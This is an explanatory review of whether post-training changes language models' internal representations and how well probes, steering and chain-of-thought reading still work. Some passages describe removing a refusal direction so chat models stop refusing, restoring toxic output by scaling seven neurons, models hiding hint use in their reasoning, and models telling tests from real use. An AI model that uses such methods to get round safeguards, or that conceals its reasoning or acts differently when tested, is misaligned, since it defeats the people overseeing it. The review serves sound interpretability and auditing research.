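# Does instruction tuning make language models harder to inspect from the inside?

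## What does instruction tuning change, and what does it mean to inspect a model from the inside?

Instruction tuning trains a language model that continues text to answer requests instead. Strictly, the term covers only the first stage of that training, but many writers use it for everything after pretraining, which is more clearly called post-training. Like any neural network, a tuned model computes with long lists of numbers. Researchers can read or change those numbers, and they can also check the reasoning a model writes out against what influenced its answer. They haven't settled whether post-training makes such inspection harder. Early reports conflicted, partly because they covered different kinds of inspection. The answer matters to anyone who audits AI systems, because the systems most people use are tuned.

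### From text prediction to a chat model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token, given the tokens so far. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights until these probabilities fit a very large body of text, often 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). The result is a base model, which behaves like an elaborate autocomplete. When Lambert gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", it continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answered the same prompt with a full sentence naming Bush and the dates of his two terms. Models that respond like Tülu are called chat models.

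Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good example answers and train the model to imitate the answers. The objective is still next-token prediction. For a prompt x and an example answer y, the loss is the sum of −ln π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) over the tokens of the answer, where π stands for the model's probabilities.

Preference training comes next. People, or other models standing in for them, look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, y⁺, against the worse one, y⁻. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these judgments in two steps. Developers first fit a reward model r, a network that scores answers, so that the probability of y⁺ beating y⁻ equals σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). They then let the language model generate answers and adjust it to increase

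average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is a frozen copy of the model as it stood after SFT. The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of ln π(y|x) − ln π₀(y|x) over answers drawn from the model in training. It is zero while the two models agree and grows as they drift apart, and β sets the price of drifting. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it learned from, and without a brake the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

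The same paper introduced a shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO). The best possible model under the RLHF objective has a known form: π₀ multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled. Turned around, this expresses the reward as β · ln(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and the extra term cancels when two answers to one prompt compete. The separate reward model therefore drops out, and developers can train directly on the pairs with the loss

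−ln σ( β · [ ln( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − ln( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

At the start of training, both ratios equal 1, so the difference in square brackets is zero and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and the difference has grown to 2. The odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one are then e², or about 7.4, times what they were in the starting model, and the loss has fallen to −ln σ(0.2), about 0.60. Each training step pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected one's down, with a weight that falls from 0.50 at the start to σ(−0.2), about 0.45, when the difference reaches 2.

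Both objectives use only probabilities and scores of output text. Neither includes a term for the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Two networks that assign the same probabilities to the same answers have the same DPO loss, however differently they work inside, and the KL penalty likewise measures drift in what the model would write. Preference training therefore doesn't directly push a model's internals to become easier or harder to understand. Any effect is a by-product, and only measurement can establish its size. Pretraining doesn't optimize for legibility either, so a base model has no designed legibility for later training to damage.

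*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced a newer training stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It keeps the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets the penalty's weight, β, to zero, reasoning that a rule-based checker stays accurate however far the model drifts. Without the penalty, no term in the objective explicitly keeps the model close to the starting model, which is one reason to consider RLVR's effects on the internals separately.

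Open recipes now combine these stages. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, then on 100 billion tokens of selected material (a step called midtraining). They then extended the length of text the model can handle and applied SFT, DPO and RLVR in turn. They released checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, from along the way, so outsiders can investigate which stage caused an internal change. With many other models, outsiders can compare only a base checkpoint and a finished chat model.

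A chat model also takes its input in a fixed layout, called the chat template. Special tokens mark where each turn begins and ends and whose turn it is, and many templates insert a system message before the user's words. In the examples in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (2024), Qwen2.5's template begins by stating that the model is Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud, and Llama 3.1's includes a knowledge cutoff and a current date. The same question can therefore reach a base model and its chat version as quite different strings of tokens.

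### Four kinds of inspection

Modern language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. A transformer holds a vector h, called the residual stream, at each token position, and every layer reads and updates it. In Llama-3.1-8B, this vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. Three of the four kinds of inspection work on h.

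A probe reads a property off it. The simplest linear probe takes the difference of two class means. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, ran true and false statements through a model, such as the claim that Seattle is in France, averaged the activations for each class, and subtracted:

w = mean of h over true statements − mean of h over false statements

The product w·h then scores any new statement. In a two-dimensional example, if the mean activation is (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones, then w is (2, 0). The midpoint between the means scores 4, which serves as the threshold. A new activation of (2.6, 5) scores 5.2, so the probe classifies the statement as true. Probe transfer means applying a probe trained on one model, unchanged, to a model derived from it.

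A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of features without being told the categories, whereas a probe looks only for what its maker chose in advance. From an activation h, the SAE computes a list of feature strengths, f = ReLU(Wh + b), where ReLU sets negative values to zero. It then rebuilds the activation as ĥ = Df + c, where each column of D is a direction, called a feature. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty on the total of f, so only a few features are active at a time. Researchers then try to name each feature from the texts that activate it. A crosscoder is a similar dictionary trained on two models at once, which shows which features a base model and its chat version share.

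Steering tests whether a direction affects behaviour. The experimenter replaces the activation h with h + αv during generation, where v is the steering vector and α its strength, and observes what the model writes. The difference between two class means can serve as v. The best-known example is the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, which is the mean activation on harmful requests minus the mean on harmless ones. When they removed that direction from a chat model's activations, the model stopped refusing.

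The fourth kind of inspection is reading the chain of thought that many models write before answering, which requires no access to activations. Its value depends on faithfulness, the degree to which the stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer. A common test adds a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that someone thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C and its reasoning never mentions the remark, the case counts as concealment. The concealment rate is the share of such cases among those in which the model followed the hint. Because the chain of thought is output text, the training objective acts on it directly when developers include it in the answers they rank, reward or train the model to imitate. The objective acts only indirectly on the activations that the other three kinds examine.

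### Three meanings of "harder to inspect"

A claim that chat models are harder to inspect can mean three different things, and evidence for one often says little about the others.

Tools built on the base model may stop working on the chat model. Du and colleagues found that a truthfulness direction learned on the base model carried over to its chat version, while one for refusal had limited effect there. Feature dictionaries trained on base models can also transfer to chat models. When a tool doesn't transfer, an auditor needs time and data to train a new probe on the chat model, but may lose nothing else.

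A more serious possibility is that instruction tuning makes the model less legible, meaning that tools trained on the chat model work less well than the same tools trained on its base model. Newly trained probes would score lower, or SAE features would be harder to name. Detecting this requires training the tool separately on each model.

The model's answers or stated reasoning may also stop agreeing with information that is still readable in its activations. This mismatch is a fault in the readout, the way a model turns what it represents into an answer. An auditor with a probe can detect the mismatch, but inspection fails when the auditor can only read the chain of thought.

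Suppose a probe trained on the base model scores 95% there but 60% on the chat model, while a new probe trained on the chat model scores 95%. Suppose also that the chat model's own answers are right 70% of the time. In this invented example, the old probe doesn't transfer and the chat model's answers are less accurate than the new probe, but a probe can still read the information as accurately as before tuning. If a study reported only the drop from 95% to 60%, readers could easily mistake it for proof that tuning had made the model harder to inspect.

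### A reason to expect little change

One influential idea suggests that instruction tuning should hardly change a model's internals. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. The researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 chosen examples, without preference training. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. On this view, if 1,000 examples are enough, they cannot have taught the model much that is new.

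In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared a tuned model with its base model token by token. They had Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 prompts and, at each position, gave its base model the prompt and the answer so far. The chat model's token was the base model's most likely next token at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens that shifted most were those that expressed style or caution, such as "However", "Here" and "cannot", and the two models differed less later in an answer.

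These figures make the base model look somewhat better than it is. At every position it was continuing the chat model's own words, and an answer that has begun well is easy to continue. The rare shifted tokens can also change the whole response, since a "cannot" near the start turns an answer into a refusal. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports that a base model given only the superficial part of what alignment adds did well on safety and detoxification, but still trailed the aligned model on grade-school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions.

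The dispute arises partly because "knowledge" and "superficial" are vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. The program can use the model's weights and can contain a prompt, a small set of added weights or compressed training data. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes sufficed for strong performance, which supports the hypothesis. But getting the most out of a pretrained checkpoint typically took megabytes to gigabytes, while post-trained checkpoints reached the same performance with programs orders of magnitude shorter. On this measure, the abilities are present before post-training, and post-training greatly shortens the program needed to reach them. Lambert calls this view elicitation.

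All of this evidence concerns behaviour. If the hypothesis also holds for the internals, it suggests that tools built for the base model should mostly work on the tuned model, and that new tools should work about as well on either. It gives much less reason to rule out a mismatch between what the model represents and what it answers, because a small change near the output could leave every representation intact and still alter which ones affect the answer.

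### What can spoil a comparison

The most mundane difficulty is the chat template, which can have a large effect. In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Nakamura (2026) ran 200 harmful requests through three base models and their chat versions, and subtracted each base model's activation from its chat version's at the last token of the prompt. Nakamura then counted how many independent directions account for 95% of the variance in these differences. The usual procedure gives the chat model its template and the base model plain text. For Llama-3.1-8B, this produced about 46 directions, averaged over layers, compared with 12 when both models were given the template. The number of directions fell 3.9-fold for Llama, 2.0-fold for Gemma-2-9B and 2.2-fold for Qwen-2.5-7B, so at least half of the apparent spread came from formatting.

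Matching the template did not settle which direction tuning had changed the model in. The leading direction still had a cosine similarity of only 0.18 to 0.39 with the refusal direction (1 would mean the same direction). When Nakamura also subtracted the average shift on 200 harmless questions, the similarity rose to between 0.50 and 0.86.

A chat template can disrupt a base model's output. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produced gibberish when prompted in chat format. The experimenters used plain prompts for the base model instead and acknowledged that their comparison mixed the effects of post-training and template handling. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) gave base and tuned models the same plain prompts, then retested 21 tuned models in their own templates because plain text might have put them at a disadvantage.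 A sounder design runs each model both ways, as *As a Language Model* (2026) does in a study of how models refer to themselves. This separates the effect of the weights from the effect of the format, although a base model's activations are still hard to interpret when it cannot parse the format.

Some base models have already seen a lot of conversation. Liu and colleagues gave several base models 500 mathematics questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each reply tried to answer the question or just continued the text. With no template, the Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest rate, and Liu and colleagues called it a nearly pure base model. They suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained on questions joined to their answers, and *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) also attributes the instruction-following of Qwen2.5 base models to synthetic data in pretraining. Adding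 a template can make such models perform worse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks with the bare question and 0.0% with the template used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

Olmo 3's developers added instruction data and reasoning traces to midtraining because this raised the base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7. They left out the special chat tokens because the model printed them in its answers when they were included. "Base" is therefore a matter of degree in recent models. A small difference between a Qwen2.5 base model and its chat version may mean that post-training changes little, or that much of the change happened before post-training. Olmo 3's data are public, so researchers can at least check what its base model was trained on.

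Finally, a base model may fail a task because it did not treat the prompt as a request. Lin and colleagues report that it typically repeats the question, invents further questions, or adds background without answering. In *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked LLaMA and Vicuna, a tuned version of LLaMA, to analyse the tone of an email. Both began by copying out the email, but only Vicuna went on to analyse its tone. LLaMA's failure does not establish that it had no representation of tone.

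Worked examples in the prompt partly help a base model do what is asked. In a small trial for *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), three examples raised the accuracy of base Gemma-2-9B by 20 to 54 percentage points, but at most 22% of its replies set out numbered steps the way the chat version's replies did. A base model's difficulty in following instructions affects the four kinds of inspection unequally. A truth probe needs only the activations on a plain statement, so the model doesn't have to understand any instruction. Chain-of-thought studies and steering experiments scored on the answers depend on the model doing what the prompt asks, so they can make a base model look less inspectable than it is.

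## How much do SFT, RLHF and DPO change a model's internal representations?

Post-training leaves some internal representations almost intact and changes others a great deal. In the models researchers have examined most closely, stored facts and the distinction between true and false statements largely survive, but the models gain a new direction for refusal. SFT usually changes representations more than preference training does, although developers also use far more data for SFT. The size of a change is a poor guide to inspectability, because a probe trained before the change can still work after a large shift, and a tiny shift in the right place can alter behaviour.

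### Facts, truth, refusal and confidence

Du and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on four properties, and added SFT-only models. For Llama, they used the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint, which starts from Meta's base model but isn't an earlier version of Meta's chat model. Differences between the Llama SFT and chat models can therefore come from the training recipe as well as the training stage.

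To locate facts, they used causal tracing, a method that copies activations from one run of a model into another. The model first judges a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and then a false one that differs only in its subject, "The city of Seattle is in France". The researchers then rerun the false statement, replacing the activation at one token and one layer with the one from the true run. If the answer moves from FALSE towards TRUE, that position carries information about the fact. Repeating this at every token and layer gives a map of where that information is.

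The maps for base and chat Llama correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements, including facts from Tülu 3's own fine-tuning data. In both models, the positions that mattered were the subject, the object and the last token. The researchers rescaled each map, set the lower half of its range to zero and sorted the rest into ten steps, so the maps are coarse and would not reveal a uniform change in strength.

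Du and colleagues also copied activations between the base and chat models. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the chat model, but activations from the chat model often failed to produce the true answer in the base model. They conclude that post-training keeps the base model's representations of facts and adds new ones. If so, someone who studied only the base model would miss some of the representations the chat model uses.

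For truth, they trained a difference-of-means probe on five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth, rotating through all six. On chat Llama's activations, the base model's probe scored between 2.3 percentage points lower and 3.8 points higher than the chat model's own probe. The base model's direction also steered the chat model about as well as the chat model's own direction did. The base direction moved it 66% to 90% of the way to full confidence in the opposite answer, and its own direction moved it 62% to 88%.

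In the same results, probes trained separately on each model were more accurate on the chat version than on the base version for four of six datasets in Llama and five of six in Mistral. In Llama, accuracy rose from 81% to 95% on statements about cities but fell from 93% to 89% on statements about inventors. There is little sign that post-training made probing harder, at least for this property.

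Refusal went differently. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction in each model from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They then removed it while the model answered 100 harmful test requests, or added it while the model answered 100 harmless ones. A response counted as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I can't". The chat version of Llama gave these results:

| Direction used on chat Llama | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
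| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98% | 0% |
| Chat model's own | 1% | 100% |
| SFT model's | 36% | 98% |
| Base model's | 95% | 8% |

The base direction controlled refusal in the base model, where adding it raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%, but it had little effect on the chat model. Gemma-2-9B behaved similarly. Removing the base direction from the chat version lowered refusals only from 98% to 87%, whereas removing the chat model's own direction lowered them to zero.

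The base direction transferred better in two cases. Adding it to the SFT version of Llama made the model refuse 85% of harmless requests. Removing it from the chat version of Qwen-1.5-0.5B cut refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% reached by removing the chat model's own direction.

Prompt format may explain part of the difference in Llama. The base and chat models used different templates, and the researchers chose the most effective token position for each, which was the fourth from last in the base model and the last in the chat model. In Gemma, they took both directions from the same layer and the last token, but transfer still failed.

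Chat models also tend to be more overconfident than their base models. Du and colleagues looked for the cause in entropy neurons, which scale the scores of all possible next tokens without changing their ranking. They used the weights of the last layer to pick the ten clearest examples in each model. Base and post-trained versions shared eight to ten of them, with very similar weights, so a change in these neurons does not explain the overconfidence. The test did not measure how strongly the neurons respond during use, and the cause is still unknown.

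### How DPO reduces toxic text

An earlier case study, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, January 2024), examined how preference training can change a model's behaviour while leaving most of the network unchanged. It used DPO to make GPT-2 medium write less toxic text. The model was already old, and its small size, about 355 million parameters, made it easier to analyse.

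Each of its 24 layers contains a block of 4,096 neurons. A neuron has a key vector k, which determines how strongly it responds to the residual stream h, and a value vector v, which it writes back:

m = g(k·h), and the neuron adds m·v to h

The function g passes large positive numbers through almost unchanged and turns negative ones into values at or just below zero.

Lee and colleagues trained a probe that recognised toxic comments with 94% accuracy. They then picked the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. The vectors they list as examples raise the probability of swearwords and insults. Subtracting one of the 128 vectors from the last layer's activations lowered the average toxicity of the model's output from 0.453 to 0.305 on an automated score, so these vectors contributed to toxic text.

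Next they trained the model on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, and the toxicity score fell to 0.208. The weights hardly changed. All of them, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their earlier values. But small changes in earlier layers shifted the residual stream away from the toxic neurons' keys, so k·h fell and those neurons added less to the residual stream.

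Much of this shift came from nearly inactive neurons, whose m is slightly negative. If training moves such a neuron's value vector a little one way, the neuron pushes the residual stream a little the other way. For example, if 2,000 neurons each have m = −0.1 and training moves each value vector by −0.001 along some direction, each neuron adds only 0.0001 along that direction, but together they add 0.2.

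The training was easy to undo because the toxic vectors were still in place. Multiplying the keys of seven toxic neurons by ten brought the toxicity score back to 0.458. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the capacity for toxic text without removing it. An auditor with access to the weights can still see the toxic vectors after the output has become clean, which is partly reassuring.

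*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which Lee co-authored, studied GPT-2 medium and three newer models. The value vectors again barely changed, but the toxic neurons mattered much less than the original account implied. When the researchers gave the 256 most toxic neurons their post-DPO activations and changed nothing else, they reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

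The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. Slightly more than half of them moved the model away from the toxic direction and the others moved it closer, which left a net reduction. Yang and colleagues then patched four large groups of neurons, including many whose value vectors point away from toxicity. This lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as much in Llama and Gemma. A change spread across so many neurons is harder to inspect because an auditor has no short list to check, although a probe can still track the net movement along the toxic direction.

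According to Lee and colleagues, a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues found a more local change. A language model fine-tuned on synthetic tasks learned "wrappers", task-specific changes in the late layers that leave most existing abilities intact. Lee and colleagues suspected that DPO's KL penalty explained the difference. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, so it might permit drastic changes in a few places, whereas DPO would have to spread out many small ones. Later measurements indicate that the penalty matters less than they suspected.

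### Changes in the weights

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared published checkpoints from before and after each training stage and counted the weights that had changed. Reinforcement learning, in which the paper includes DPO, updated roughly 5% to 30% of a model's weights, while SFT updated 85% to 94%. In Tülu 3, DPO left 81% of the weights unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter version and 95% in the 70-billion-parameter version. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning applied directly to its base model.

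"Unchanged" means a weight moved by no more than 0.00001, so most of the tiny shifts that Lee and colleagues found in GPT-2 would probably count as unchanged. The weights that changed were scattered across nearly every layer. The update to each weight matrix also had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank, so it could affect almost any direction in the activations passing through. Changing a small share of the weights could therefore still change a large share of the representations.

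Mukherjee and colleagues repeated DPO, training only the sparse set of weights that had changed in the first run, and got nearly the same model. In the new model, 94% of the weights matched those of the fully trained one, and all of them matched within 0.0001.

SimPO and ORPO left 86.5% and 76.9% of weights unchanged without using a KL penalty, so the penalty doesn't seem necessary for sparse changes. Mukherjee and colleagues instead suggest that a model needs little adjustment when it learns from answers close to what it would already write. SFT also made sparse changes when its examples came from rejection sampling, which keeps only the better answers among those the model generates. How unfamiliar the training text is may therefore matter more than whether developers use SFT or preference training.

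The amount of training at each stage matters too. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B went through SFT on about 2.3 million examples, DPO on about 200,000 pairs and reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. Comparing its released checkpoints therefore measures what each stage did in that recipe, but not what equal amounts of each kind of training would do.

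### Changes in the activations

In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also found that SFT changed the model's internal representations more than DPO did. In a controlled experiment, they started from the same Llama-3.1-8B base model each time and used SFT, DPO or both to increase or decrease either repetition or sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated views. For each behaviour, they selected the neurons that best predicted it and found the small subspace that captured most of the variation in those neurons. They then measured the average angle between the base model's subspace and the trained model's, where 0° means the two coincide.

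SFT rotated the subspace by 25° on average and DPO by 8°. When DPO followed SFT, as it does in most training recipes, the subspace ended up 29° to 36° from the base model's, farther in every case than after SFT alone.

The old subspace remained useful despite the 25° angle. After SFT, it separated examples of the behaviour from other examples 81% to 97% as well as the new subspace did, by the researchers' measure. After DPO alone, it did as well as the new one. This is direct evidence that a representation can move noticeably without making an old measurement useless.

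One weakness of the comparison is that DPO may have changed the model's internal representations less than SFT partly because it changed the behaviour less. The two DPO runs on sycophancy were meant to push the model in opposite directions, but they ended with similar scores on one behavioural measure, 0.37 and 0.34. The corresponding SFT runs ended at 0.89 and 0.44.

Checkpoints from complete post-training recipes also show the largest jump at SFT. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) used a probe to read information that OLMo-2-7B had to track from its prompt. The probe's accuracy rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after SFT, then levelled off through DPO and RLVR. The base model itself failed to recall the information in 194 of 400 cases, compared with 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. By this measure, SFT made the model both easier to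 inspect and better at the task, though the comparison cannot establish which stage formed the underlying representation.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar pattern in whether a model distinguishes a test from ordinary use, which matters to auditors. They built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts. Each pair set the same task, once as if for a real user and once as if for an evaluator. They checked whether the direction separated benchmark questions from real conversations in four checkpoints of Olmo 3: the base model, SFT, DPO and the final reasoning model, Think.

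The base models could already make the distinction. The probe's accuracy rose markedly after SFT and then stayed about the same. The direction also changed little after SFT. The cosine similarity between the directions from any two post-trained checkpoints was at least 0.998, but their similarity to the base model's direction was only 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.83 in the 32-billion-parameter one. Heidari and colleagues formatted prompts with each model's own template, so differences in format may account for part of that gap.

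Reading the models' responses gave a less tidy picture. A language model judged whether each response showed any sign of awareness of being tested:

| Responses with some sign of awareness | Base | SFT | DPO | Think |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.9% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 6.1% |

Within each checkpoint, the prompts that the probe scored as most test-like were not reliably more likely to draw such remarks. The correlation between probe scores and remarks stayed below 0.19, and in most of the finished models a random direction correlated with the remarks about as strongly. Someone who read only the responses would therefore learn little about the distinction that the probe detected.

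Steering changed in yet another way. Heidari and colleagues state in their abstract that the effects of steering grew at every training stage, but their detailed results support this only for the 7-billion-parameter model. In the larger model, the effect was strongest in the base version, weakened after SFT and partly recovered in Think. The results for one property therefore depend on the kind of inspection and, for steering, also on model size.

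Broader measures don't always single out SFT either. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tracked effective rank, roughly the number of directions across which a model's activations spread. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i, the effective rank is

exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

The effective rank is 2 when two directions have equal shares and about 1.4 when the split is 90% to 10%. Across the checkpoints of Tülu 3.1, SFT and DPO increased the effective rank, while RLVR reduced it.

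Model size can also change which stage has the largest effect. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how much post-training narrowed the range of stories that OLMo-2 models would write. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT narrowed it by 42% and DPO by 21%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, SFT narrowed it by 15% and DPO by 26%. These figures describe outputs, and internal representations may not change in the same way, but they are a reason not to assume that SFT always has the largest effect.

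### Why small changes can matter and similar activations can mislead

A model's choice of words is very sensitive to its activations in certain directions. As *MetaSteer* (2026) sets out, the model's preference for one next token, a, over another, b, is a simple product:

ln π(a|x) − ln π(b|x) = h · (eₐ − e_b)

Here h is the final activation, and eₐ and e_b are the model's output vectors for tokens a and b. Suppose h has length 100, eₐ − e_b has length 2, and their dot product is −1, so b is 2.7 times as likely as a. Moving h by one unit along eₐ − e_b adds 2 to the product. Now a is 2.7 times as likely as b, although the old and new activations have a cosine similarity above 0.9999. When two candidate answers differ in a single token, DPO pushes the final activation along this direction. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next, so one early change can redirect a whole answer.

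Measures of overall similarity can also miss changes in the information that an auditor wants. The directions with the most variance dominate many of these measures, but they may not carry that information. When Li and colleagues tested the pretrained OLMo-2-7B on a set of science questions, removing the ten most variable directions from its representations lowered accuracy only from 97.0% to 96.6%. Keeping only those ten reduced it to 15.5%, so nearly all the information needed for these questions lay outside them.

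Even when a property stays readable, the model may use it differently. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* followed a version of Olmo 3 7B through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's recall of information from the prompt fell from 0.59 to 0.51, while a probe retrained along the way showed no detectable trend. This is weak evidence that the representation stayed stable, because a small decline could have gone unnoticed. But it is consistent with the model still representing the information and reading it out less accurately. *Represented but misread* (2026) examines that possibility in six base models and their post-trained versions.

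A large change in a model's representations does not necessarily make the model harder to inspect. Base Llama's refusal direction was obsolete in the chat model, but Du and colleagues needed only a few hundred prompts to find a replacement. The new direction steered the chat model more reliably than the old one had steered the base model.

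## Do linear probes still work after instruction tuning?

Linear probes usually still work after instruction tuning, at least for the few properties that researchers have tested on both a base model and its chat version. A probe for harmful requests ranks prompts about as well in the chat model as in the base model, even though the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts turns by up to 34°. Further training breaks some probes, but a new probe trained on the updated model recovers most of the lost accuracy. A more serious doubt, for both base and chat models, is that these probes may mainly detect alarming words rather than harmfulness.

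Researchers test whether existing probes still work by taking a probe trained on the base model and applying it unchanged to the chat model (a transferred probe). They test whether the information is still readable by training a new probe on the chat model (a fresh probe).

Probes can move between the base and chat models without conversion because the chat model starts from the base model's weights and keeps the same layers and vector size. Models of different sizes don't match in this way, so Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, had to learn a linear map from one residual stream to the other before transferring probes.

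### A probe for harmful requests

The most direct test is *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026). It covers four base models, each with two successors, the developer's own chat model and a reasoning model from the company DeepSeek. DeepSeek distilled each reasoning model by fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 examples prepared with its larger R1 model.

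Tsatsos trained the probe on the 450 prompts of XSTest, which is designed to catch models that refuse too much. It has 250 safe prompts that sound alarming and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same vocabulary. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, and its unsafe counterpart asks about killing a person. Tsatsos averaged the residual stream over the last eight tokens of each prompt at one layer and fitted a logistic regression to these averages. The probe scores a prompt with averaged activation x as w·x + b, where w is the fitted weight vector and b is the fitted offset. Tsatsos always tested the probe on kinds of prompt excluded from its training data, rotating through eight groups.

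The measure of success is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. For example, if two unsafe prompts score 0.9 and 0.6, and three safe ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the unsafe prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

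On XSTest, the probes gave these AUCs:

| Base model | Base probe on base model | Base probe on chat model | Fresh probe on chat model | Rotation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 34° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17° |

Moving the probe from the base model to the chat model changed its AUC by −0.006 to +0.027. Moving it to the distilled model changed its AUC by −0.011 to +0.010, with rotations of 31° to 35°. Fresh probes trained on the chat models scored 0.010 to 0.027 higher than the transferred probes, so reusing the old probe gives a slightly lower AUC than retraining, which a comparison with the base model alone would not show. In all four families, the fresh probes also scored higher than the base probes had on the base models, so by this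 measure post-training made the distinction slightly easier to read.

The differences are small compared with the uncertainty. The eight training sets overlap heavily, so the calculated error margins are too narrow, and some families could still have lost a few hundredths. The agreement across four families is better evidence than any single number.

Tsatsos also tried the probes on prompts from OR-Bench, another benchmark for excessive refusal, where they had to separate 655 toxic prompts from 1,319 that sound harmful but are benign. The base probes did much worse on this task, with AUCs of 0.669 to 0.840 on the base models. Moving them to a successor again did little harm. The AUC rose by 0.011 to 0.053 on the chat models and changed by −0.015 to +0.042 on the distilled ones. Fresh probes beat the transferred ones by 0.02 to 0.06 on three of the chat models and did about 0.03 worse on the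 fourth, Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Models trained by reinforcement learning alone could not provide a useful test of whether probes still work after training, because their activations barely changed. In a preliminary run, those activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's.

Tsatsos gave every model plain text without a chat template, so a base model and its successors received identical tokens, but people do not normally use chat models that way. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that a truth probe trained on one kind of arithmetic statement transferred only weakly to factual statements when the prompt contained no instruction. When the prompt asked for a judgment of truth, the AUC on factual statements averaged 0.96. A chat template might therefore help or hurt a transferred probe, and Tsatsos's plain-text results can't settle which.

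### Why a 30-degree turn costs so little

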